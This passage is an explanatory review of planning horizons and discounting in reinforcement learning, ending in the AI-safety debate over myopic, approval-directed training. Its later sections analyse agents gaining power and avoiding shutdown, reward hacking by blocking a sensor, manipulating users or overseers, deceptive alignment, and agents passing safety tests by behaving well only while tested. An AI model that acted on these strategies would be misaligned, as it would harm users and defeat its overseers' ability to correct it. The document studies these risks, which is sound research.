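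The postponing agent with a two-step horizon has exactly two equilibria. In one it stops at any odd-numbered step, and in the other at any even-numbered step. If the next player is going to stop, the present player gains by waiting for the slightly larger reward. If the next player is going to wait, every later reward lies beyond the present player's horizon, so the present player stops. The agent collects 1/2 in the odd equilibrium and 2/3 in the even one, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one it ends up in. Lattimore and Hutter count this as a further reason to use consistent weights. For those who cannot use them, Lesmana and Pun provide algorithms that learn an equilibrium policy by working backwards from the last step.

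Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, keep non-exponential discounting but avoid the reversals by fixing the weights at the start of the run and letting the policy depend on how much time has passed. They argue that the hyperbolic agent Fedus and colleagues built in 2019 was flawed because it used the same policy at every step. An agent that should take the 10 at its first step and wait for the 15 at its sixth needs a policy that depends on the step. Their time-dependent version reached high returns faster in a simple environment and did better on Atari games.

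The method works with any weights that never increase over time, so the designer still has to choose them. The effect of that choice can depend on the agent's other preferences, such as its attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues compared hyperbolic weights with exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 on a small grid with six destinations. They calculated that hyperbolic weights lead an agent that cares only about expected reward to a nearer destination, but lead two risk-averse agents to a more distant one. Hyperbolic weights penalise short delays more than γ = 0.8 does and long delays less, which makes a distant but safer payoff relatively attractive.

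### Doing without a discount factor

The average-reward standard avoids the choice of γ by ranking policies on their average reward per step over an unlimited run. On the endless machine, preparing once and then working averages 2 per step, while always working averages 1, so preparing ranks higher.

The drawback is that the rewards from any finite period don't affect the average. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then prepares also averages 2. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes this standard as often "too asymptotic". *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) adds that a small change in a policy can make its average jump suddenly. Many algorithms therefore rely on assumptions about the environment that may be hard to check.

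Blackwell optimality is stricter. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. This rules out wasting a million steps, because preparing immediately has a higher discounted return for every γ between 1/2 and 1.

At least one such policy exists in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. For any two fixed policies, the difference between their discounted values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. This difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, so the ranking of the two policies cannot change beyond the last of them. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a γ beyond which none of the rankings change. For the policies of always working and preparing first, the difference is (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at γ = 1/2.

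Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. They prove that it exists and derive an upper bound for it when the rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. Anyone who knows the environment can then find a Blackwell-optimal policy by picking a γ above the bound and using standard methods for discounted problems.

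But the required γ may be extremely close to 1. Suppose that preparation takes 1,000 steps without reward and then permanently raises output by 0.1%. Preparing is better only if γ is above about 0.999999, which corresponds to an expected lifetime of a million steps. A Blackwell-optimal agent prepares anyway, because it accepts any finite delay in return for a permanent gain, however small. So this standard still chooses a horizon, at the far-sighted extreme, and so does the average-reward standard.

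Learning what that extreme requires is also difficult. Boone and Tuynman give an example in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is exactly 0, the averages tie and the better policy depends on a one-off reward. If θ is slightly positive, the second policy is better regardless of that reward. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0.

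In such a case, the probability of error of Boone and Tuynman's algorithm still shrinks to zero over time, but the learner can never certify that its answer is right. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both the average reward and the temporary gains on the way to it. The same condition applies to learning an average-optimal policy.

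Blackwell optimality can still be useful when the designer wants distant rewards to count almost as much as immediate ones. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. With γ just below 1, a correct answer loses a little value with each extra token. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 has the shortest average response among the most accurate policies. A lower γ could favour short answers that are more often wrong.

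### Planning less far with a poor model

So far the horizon has been part of the goal. There is also a case for planning over a shorter horizon even when the goal is far-sighted. An agent usually has to estimate the effects of its actions from limited data, and longer plans rely more heavily on those estimates.

Suppose preparation on the endless machine never works, but the agent's model wrongly predicts that it will. An agent with γ above 1/2 and no way to correct its model prepares forever and earns nothing. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the faulty prediction and earns 1 per step.

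Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate the agent, γ_eval, from the one the agent plans with, γ. The agent finds the best policy for γ in its estimated model. Its planning loss is the difference in value between the truly optimal policy and the agent's policy, measured in the real environment with γ_eval, at the state where that difference is largest.

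One explanation for the benefit of a smaller discount factor γ is that it protects against overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. With the rewards fixed, γ determines which policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If γ = 0 and no rewards tie, there is only one such policy, because the transitions don't matter. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. With A actions and S states, a large enough γ allows at least A^(S−2) policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. For two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more candidates is more likely to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong.

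Their bound on the planning loss adds the cost of ignoring later rewards to the cost of errors in the model. If each action has been sampled n times in each state, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the loss is no larger than

R[1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²]√(log(2SAN/δ)/2n)

where R is the highest possible reward and N is the number of policies that γ admits. The part in the first pair of brackets is the difference between the two expected lifetimes, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The remaining part grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gathers data. The γ that minimises the total is therefore often below γ_eval, and it rises as n grows.

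The bound is more useful for explaining this pattern than for choosing γ. With ten states, two actions, ten samples of each action, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the model-error part alone is at least 115R, but no policy can lose more than 100R if γ_eval is 0.99.

In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the true environment.

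The best γ was well below 0.99 on average at every dataset size, and it rose with the amount of data. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed value at each size.

These random problems probably favour short horizons. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so an agent is seldom many steps from a good state. A short horizon would do much worse on a problem that requires many preparatory steps.

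Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in RockSample, a larger benchmark problem. The agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

This case for a short horizon weakens as the agent learns. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best γ rises with more data and with better prior knowledge of the environment. When the model is exact, a shorter planning horizon saves computation but cannot improve the result. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines which features of a problem limit the loss from shallow planning in that case. The accuracy argument therefore supports a short planning horizon as a temporary means to a long-term goal, but gives no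 reason to make the goal itself short-sighted.

A model may also be reliable in some situations and not in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate planning horizon for each state based on the model's accumulated error around it. This made learning more efficient than it was with the comparison methods.

The best planning depth can be shorter than the distance a model can reliably predict. In tests on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, *Certified World Models* (2026) calculated how many steps ahead two learned models could reliably predict. The limits were 82 and 156 steps, but the best planning depths were half that, at 41 and 78. Planning to the full limit earned slightly less reward than planning to a depth chosen by trial and error, and the paper reports its overall result as inconclusive.

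Uncertainty about the task can have a similar effect to uncertainty in the model. *Eureka* (2026), on AI agents for scientific discovery, assumes that a planned step is worthwhile only if the probability that it will still be needed exceeds a fixed threshold. If greater uncertainty does not raise that probability at any depth, it cannot lengthen the best planning horizon.

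## What a longer horizon gives an agent reason to do

An agent that counts later rewards can gain by controlling whatever those rewards depend on. On the work-or-prepare machine, this includes the sensor as well as the tool. For other agents, it may include their off switch or the preferences of the people they serve.

### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to work out which quantities an agent could gain from controlling. The diagram has a node for the agent's action and one for each state and reward that follows, with arrows from causes to effects. The rewards that count towards the agent's objective are called utility nodes. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly.

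Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved a test for diagrams with a single decision. The diagram allows a control incentive over a quantity exactly when the arrows lead from the action to that quantity and from there to a utility node. (A utility node that the action can reach passes the test itself.) For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the relevant routes look like this:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

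Here aᵢ is the action, sᵢ is the state it produces and rⱼ is the reward at some later step. The return includes every reward up to the end of the episode, so every later state and reward lies on such a route.

The theorem compares this agent with one optimised a single step at a time, with an overseer's approval replacing later rewards. The second agent's actions still affect later states, but those states don't affect its score for the present action, so the paths to later rewards no longer end at a utility node.

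| Quantity | Control incentive for the one-step agent? | Control incentive for the ordinary agent? |
|---|---|---|
| State that the action produces | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for the action | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer's approval of the action | Yes | Not part of its objective |
| Later states | No | Yes |
| Later rewards | No | Yes |

A "No" entry means that there is no route, and so no incentive, whatever the rewards are. A "Yes" entry means only that a route exists, so there may be an incentive, depending on the numbers. For example, an ordinary agent gains nothing by controlling later states if they all give the same reward.

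The theorem means that, in the machine example, a one-step agent has no incentive to block the sensor for the sake of later counts. But it does have an incentive to control the overseer's approval. Suppose the overseer gives 3 points for anything that looks like maintenance and 1 point for working. If the agent can pass off blocking the sensor as maintenance, it scores higher by doing so than by working. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has reason to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well.

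This remaining incentive is only to get the present action approved. The agent has no reason to flatter the overseer today so that the overseer will approve tomorrow's actions more readily. But misleading the overseer about the present action may be enough to cause the damage, because an overseer who approves the block has rewarded the first step of the hack.

An agent can also do harm that it has no incentive to do, such as setting up a multi-step hack by accident. Suppose the machine earns a small reward for clearing its bench, and the only free space for a loose tray is in front of the sensor. The one-step agent puts the tray there for the immediate reward, and the sensor counts double from then on.

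For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot straightforwardly prove that short-sighted optimisation rules out any class of reward hacks. In their three-step example, an agent that counts reward over one step happens to take a path with a total reward of 91, while an agent that counts reward over two steps takes a path worth −91. A longer horizon is guaranteed to do at least as well only if it covers the whole task. They still consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than planned ones, because few long strategies look good and turn out badly, and an agent that isn't searching for them is unlikely to find one. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about how common such strategies are, and the diagram provides no evidence about that.

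### Power and the discount factor

The control-incentive theorem identifies which variables an agent could gain by controlling, but not which way the agent would push them. For example, an agent might have an incentive to control its off switch because it would score higher if it were switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which way agents would push for most of the reward functions they might have.

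They define the power of a state as the average value an agent can achieve from it across many possible reward functions. In their setting each state s has a reward R(s), and the formula is

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the best discounted return from s under the reward function R, and the average E is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an amount per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

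Their main example is a small graph. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or switch off:

- Going left leads through a passage to two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 for as long as it likes, but after one step in L2 it has to return to L1.
- Going right leads through another passage to R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either, or move between them.
- Switching off leads to a state that the agent can never leave.

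If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the power of three of these states is as follows:

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that is off gets the same random reward at every step, which averages 0.5. From R1 the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. From L1 it also has two states to choose from at the next step, so when γ is near 0 it has as much power as in R1. But it can be in L2 only every other step, and this restriction matters more as γ rises.

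The discount factor also affects which first action is best. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the rewards of the three states it can enter next, which are the two passages and the off state. Each has the same chance of paying most. When γ is close to 1, the passages hardly matter and the agent compares the places where it can end up:

| First action | Chance of being best, γ = 0 | Chance of being best, γ near 1 |
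|---|---|---|
| Left | 33% | 29% |
| Right | 33% | 47% |
| Switch off | 33% | 24% |

Switching off is still best for almost a quarter of reward functions, because the rewards are random and the off state sometimes gets the highest one. That fraction shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. If the agent could instead settle in any of 1,000 other states, with rewards drawn in the same way, switching off would be best for only one reward function in 1,001.

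The theorems do not require random rewards of this kind. They start from any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards among states. One action "tends" to be optimal over another if it is better in at least as many of these versions as it is worse. The proof pairs each version in which left is strictly better with one in which right is strictly better, made by swapping the rewards of the left-hand and right-hand states, so left can never be better more often than right.

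Going right can also be better without a matching case in which going left is better. Suppose L2 and R2 each give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0. In the long run, the agent can average 1 per step on the right but only 1/2 on the left. Swapping the two sides leaves these rewards unchanged, so going right is better both before and after the swap.

This argument works at every γ, and going right has a strict advantage for some sets of rewards whenever γ is between 0 and 1. The tendency therefore doesn't require a long horizon. But the argument requires one side of the graph to contain an exact copy of the other, including the routes, and few realistic environments are that symmetrical. At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues rank policies by average reward, so only the places where the agent can end up matter, and not the routes to them. The theorems then cover many more environments.

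If an agent can stay indefinitely in at least two states besides shutdown, then for most reward functions the policy with the highest average reward does not end in shutdown. Because the agent can't leave shutdown once it is there, such a policy must avoid it completely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in Pac-Man where moving left means being caught by a ghost. Most reward functions are unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score, but most still make staying alive better on average, because thousands of other outcomes remain possible.

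The proof of this result covers only γ = 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the results about optimal actions carry over in the same way. Seeking power is also not always optimal. Power is an average, so a few reward functions with very high returns can raise it, and the paper includes an environment where going to the state with the most power is suboptimal under most reward functions.

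The theorems are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment, so applying the results to them takes several further steps. The claim about "most reward functions" also counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues recognise this, though they suspect it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem. They also say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

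*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) addresses the first of these gaps by extending the results from optimal policies to "retargetable" decision procedures, which can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. It also shows that more of the parameter settings lead to power-seeking when there is more power to gain. These results do not require perfect optimisation, but counting the possible settings does not determine which one a particular training run will produce.

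In the thesis, Turner took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. A year later, in May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post that first presented them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Turner stands by the post's narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The note refers readers to another of Turner's posts, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

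The objection resembles the earlier distinction between reward and utility. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 does not necessarily follow an optimal policy for γ = 0.99, or for any γ. The theorems describe what a far-sighted objective favours, not whether training instils that objective.

### When the agent can change the person

So far the reward function has stayed fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) considers agents whose reward comes from a person they can change. In the paper's model, the person's "cognitive state" includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. The person scores each action according to their state at the time, and the return is the sum of those scores.

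On one definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes the person's state develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. This definition is broader than that of a control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, an agent rewarded only for acting randomly would have an incentive to influence people, in this sense, if its random actions changed them.

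Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are usually harmless. They cite a paper by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt in which a simulated recommender system violated the stability condition that would make side effects safe to ignore. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that accidental hacks are much less dangerous, at least for systems that deal with people.

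Researchers had disagreed about how the horizon affects an agent's incentives to influence. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, some found incentives to influence even at a horizon of one step, and some suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

**A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and rules none out.** Some kinds, such as teaching someone a complicated idea, take many steps. If one takes N steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than N cannot finish it during training, so training cannot reward the result.

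**Influence has more time to pay for itself.** In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on his state when the system acts:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
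| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Starting from the natural state, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |

Influence increases total reward if the interaction lasts at least three steps, and at those lengths no mixture of the two actions does better than showing conspiracy theories every time. If the interaction has no end, influence increases total discounted reward when γ is above 0.55, or an expected lifetime of about 2.2 steps.

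The result is the same under the local standard based on Q*. With five steps left, doing nothing and then acting optimally earns 10 + 200 = 210, while starting immediately earns 300. Respecting Bob's wishes at the first step therefore has a rational value loss of 90.

A one-step agent leaves the natural Bob alone, since influencing him would lose it 100 in reward. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the same agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories, because that gains it 100 and stopping would lose it 100. A short horizon preserves whatever state the person is in, even if somebody else manipulated them into it.

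One could object that if Bob's scores are correct, the agent should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a person's scores can be added up over time, and that 100 points from the influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 from the natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Perhaps the natural Bob should state a larger loss when the horizon is longer, so that the gain from influencing him never exceeds the loss. But the influenced Bob could then raise his scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their numbers without end.

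Bob's case can be retold with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but once she has more energy she wants the nudges to continue. Many people would approve of this influence. But the horizon that makes it worthwhile to nudge Diana also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob. The same is true of sharpening the tool and blocking the sensor, since a horizon that makes the first worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile.

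A theorem generalises the conspiracy example. It assumes a finite, deterministic environment where the person starts with one of two reward functions. The agent can permanently switch them to the other by taking a certain action in a state it can reach. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the switch than any policy can earn without it, then all optimal policies influence the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

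In the proof, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward by reaching the right state and making the switch, but its gain grows with every further step. If it loses 1,000 in total and then gains 0.1 per step, it recovers the loss after 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be, so it is compatible with influence that yields a net gain only over centuries. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, since he can return to his natural state, but the same reasoning applies.

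The condition about averages is the important one. It holds when people are easier to please in the long run after a system has influenced them, but sometimes they are harder to please.

**The long-run costs of influence start to count.** In the second main example, a recommender system can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned and later recommendations earn less. To give it some made-up numbers, suppose that news earns 2 and clickbait earns 3, but after any clickbait everything earns 1. Three agents with five items to show would then behave as follows:

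| Agent | What it shows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next item | Clickbait first, after which its choice makes no difference | 7 |
| Always counts the next two items | News five times | 10 |
| Counts all the items that remain | News four times, then clickbait | 11 |

Only the one-step agent shows clickbait at the start. The two-step agent never shows it, because at every step the lost reward from the next item outweighs the extra click. Avoiding clickbait was also one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

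The last row shows a complication that Carroll and colleagues discuss in an appendix. If the horizon is a fixed end date, the agent becomes short-sighted as the end approaches, and it shows clickbait at the last step because it has no later reward to lose. If the horizon moves forward with the agent, there is always a next item to protect, which prevents this bad last step. A moving horizon can also cause endless postponement, as in an earlier example.

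### Why no horizon removes every incentive

The three effects can combine, so one form of influence may pay at some horizons and not at others. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. The totals are:

| Steps counted | Leave the person alone | Influence them | Is influence the better choice? |
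|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | No, and one step is too short to change the person |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Yes |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | No |

A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive for influence at either, even though there is one at every horizon from 6 to 15. In another constructed example, influence is optimal at odd horizons but not at even ones, however long the horizon gets. Carroll and colleagues think such a case is very unlikely in practice. They expect that for most forms of influence, whether it is optimal stops changing once the horizon is long enough.

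The larger difficulty is that a real system can influence people in several ways at once, each worthwhile to the system over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a recommender that could either mislead users with clickbait or make them addicted. Clickbait is worthwhile at a horizon of one step, while making someone addicted takes longer. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make addiction worthwhile, and shortening it again may bring the clickbait back. If the ranges overlap or meet, every horizon leaves at least one incentive in place. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon alone cannot guarantee to remove every incentive to influence people.

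Even a one-step horizon offers little protection if the person scores the action after it has changed them. Suppose Bob gives his score at the end of the step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the action 100, but if it does nothing, he gives it 10. The one-step agent then has reason to convert him, although it had reason not to when he gave his scores in advance.

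This matters for language models because developers often train them on the judgements of people who have already read the answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Much the same incentive remains in the theorem on control incentives, where the one-step agent can gain by misleading the overseer who approves its actions. In both cases the agent gains within a single step, so shortening the horizon further would not help.

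The other approach is to change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues find problems with all eight objectives they compare. For example, an agent that always judges outcomes by the person's initial preferences would leave the natural Bob alone, but if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one.

The most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, since the natural Bob objects. It also rules out nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects too, so the personal trainer would have to do nothing.

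## The dispute over short-sighted training as a safety measure

Shortening an agent's horizon removes only some of its incentives. How useful this is as a safety measure depends on which incentives matter most and what the designer gives up to remove them. Safety researchers have argued about this for more than a decade, often in forum posts and comments. Most of the argument concerns one design, in which an overseer judges each action when the agent takes it and no later reward counts.

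### Approval instead of a goal

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the design in 2014, using an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, as opposed to goal-directed behaviour.

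Arthur can still take actions whose benefits come only later, because Hugh can rate them highly for those benefits. But Hugh's judgement limits how well Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when a stronger move is available. Christiano hoped to overcome this limit by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together.

In return, Christiano expected design mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh can notice and correct. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since a correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

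Hugh does have to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, and still gives 0 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, Arthur takes the detour.

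Another hope is that short-sighted training will prevent deception during training. A model with a goal its developers would reject could behave well until training ends, so that nobody modifies it, and then pursue the goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It means giving something up now for a later gain, so a model that cares only about its present answer seems to have no reason to do it. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, values short-sighted reasoning mainly for this reason.

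*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) returns to Christiano's idea and explains how it could also protect the overseer from manipulation. If the agent evaluates its plans by the overseer's present judgement, as with the scores Bob gave in advance, a plan to brainwash the overseer gets a low score. The post compares the agent to someone who admires an honest friend. This person would love the friend's approval but dislikes the thought of winning it by a trick, because they can imagine what the friend would think of the trick.

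The post leaves two problems open. Nobody can inspect every plan an AI considers, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, and the stand-in's judgments may differ from the real person's. The stand-in also knows only what the overseer knows, so it can't evaluate a nanotechnology plan that relies on concepts the overseer doesn't know. Christiano had proposed ways to deal with both problems, but the post rejects them as unworkable.

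### A ban on capable long-term planners

Another response to the dangers of far-sighted agents is to forbid the most capable ones. In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including agents not produced by reinforcement learning. They would prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

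They favour a ban over mandatory safety tests because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes how a dangerous agent could pass. The agent might recognise the test and behave harmlessly until it ends, or behave harmlessly until a set date by which its developers will have released it. Both strategies require patience, so a good test result should be more informative about an agent that really is short-sighted.

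But a ban needs a way to identify long-term planners, and the training horizon is not a reliable guide. In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that an agent could realistically learn to plan far ahead from rewards for single actions. A rule based on the discount factor would miss such an agent. The 2025 paper instead proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate.

### Ngo's objections

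Ngo considered an agent with γ = 0 whose reward is M(s, a), the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Ngo argued that training an agent this way makes reinforcement learning much harder without a clear gain in safety.

Short-sighted training is harder because the overseer has to supply the foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer only needs to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. The developers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could use a simple reward. Ngo thought the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but an overseer who gives approval has to decide before there is a reply.

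Ngo also argued that the agent may reason about the future anyway. Suppose the overseer's approval of each action equals its Q*. To predict which action will get the most approval, it helps to work out where each one leads, just as it does for an ordinary far-sighted agent. And this correspondence works in both directions, since for any approval function M, the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

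has M as its Q*. This is the Bellman equation, rearranged.

The five-step machine from earlier sections shows why this matters. Suppose it can work, sharpen its tool or block its sensor. Sharpening doubles real output, and blocking doubles the registered count. The best totals that can follow each first action are:

| First action | Real items | Registered items |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen | 8 | 12 |
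| Work | 7 | 9 |
| Block | 6 | 12 |

A far-sighted agent rewarded with the registered count sharpens the tool and also blocks the sensor. Suppose instead that an overseer who understands the machine uses the real totals as approval ratings. A one-step agent trained on these ratings, 8, 7 and 6, sharpens the tool first and never blocks the sensor. No discount factor could produce this behavior with the registered count as the reward.

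The apparent success of short-sighted training here comes from judging the actions by their real output. With γ = 1, Ngo's formula turns the ratings into rewards of 8 − 8 = 0 for sharpening, 7 − 6 = 1 for working and 6 − 6 = 0 for blocking, which equal the real output of each action. A far-sighted agent with those rewards would behave just as well, so the short horizon adds nothing once the overseer can judge actions by real output.

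The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. If an agent can raise the feedback at certain steps, a far-sighted one will learn to seek out those steps, but a short-sighted one shouldn't do so systematically. Ngo doubted that this matters much in practice. An agent is unlikely to find and alter its training code by accident, and one that does so on purpose already has the intentions that the training was supposed to prevent.

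The equivalence also doesn't show that approval training is as dangerous as ordinary training, because the danger depends on how the overseer chooses the ratings. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if an overseer chose every rating at random, the formula would still produce a matching reward function, but nobody would expect the agent to seek power.

Ngo argues that short-sighted training can still reinforce manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book become a bestseller. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and so encounters a version of the propaganda. If it is persuasive, the overseer rates the first paragraph a little higher, which reinforces the plan to manipulate.

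One objection is that the overseer's predictions might be too vague to reproduce the propaganda. Ngo replied that they would then be too vague for other demanding tasks. For example, an overseer who trains an agent to build a rocket has to know, when the agent makes a particular bolt, whether the rocket will need it months later. Persuasion might depend on finer details than engineering does, but Ngo thought the opposite was more likely.

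Ngo discussed a compromise called semi-myopia, where the overseer watches the whole run and then approves or disapproves each action. Watching the run is much easier than predicting it, but this brings back an incentive that approval was meant to remove, because if ten actions together mislead the overseer about the final result, all ten get more approval.

### Whose errors are worse?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted reasoning. Shah argued for short-sighted training because small errors in a reward can give an agent reason to do something catastrophic, while small errors in approval probably won't. Shah's example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because this earned more reward. A person judging each move would not have approved.

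Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever leads to more berries, and gaining power leads to more berries, the agent learns to gain power. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice such an attempt could also penalise it through an ordinary reward.

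The size of the errors does not settle the dispute. Suppose every approval is within ε of the true Q*. The agent loses at most 2ε at each step, or 2Hε over H steps. If instead every reward is within ε of the correct one, a far-sighted agent also loses at most 2Hε, because the errors change the value of any policy by at most Hε. Errors in approvals may well be larger, because an approval has to account for the whole future, while a reward covers only one step. Shah's claim therefore has to depend on the kind of mistakes people make. They may fail to foresee a loophole in a reward they have written, but still object when they see the agent about to use it.

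Shah and Ngo agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought they often do. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and Shah doubted that they decide this by predicting outcomes. Ngo was more concerned with agents that invent new strategies, which the overseer has no established habits for judging.

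Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the agent. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and each helps the judge find flaws in the other's arguments. In another, iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and together they train the next assistant. Shah conceded that if the agent were more capable than its overseer, short-sighted training might be little or no better than ordinary reinforcement learning at making the agent generalise correctly.

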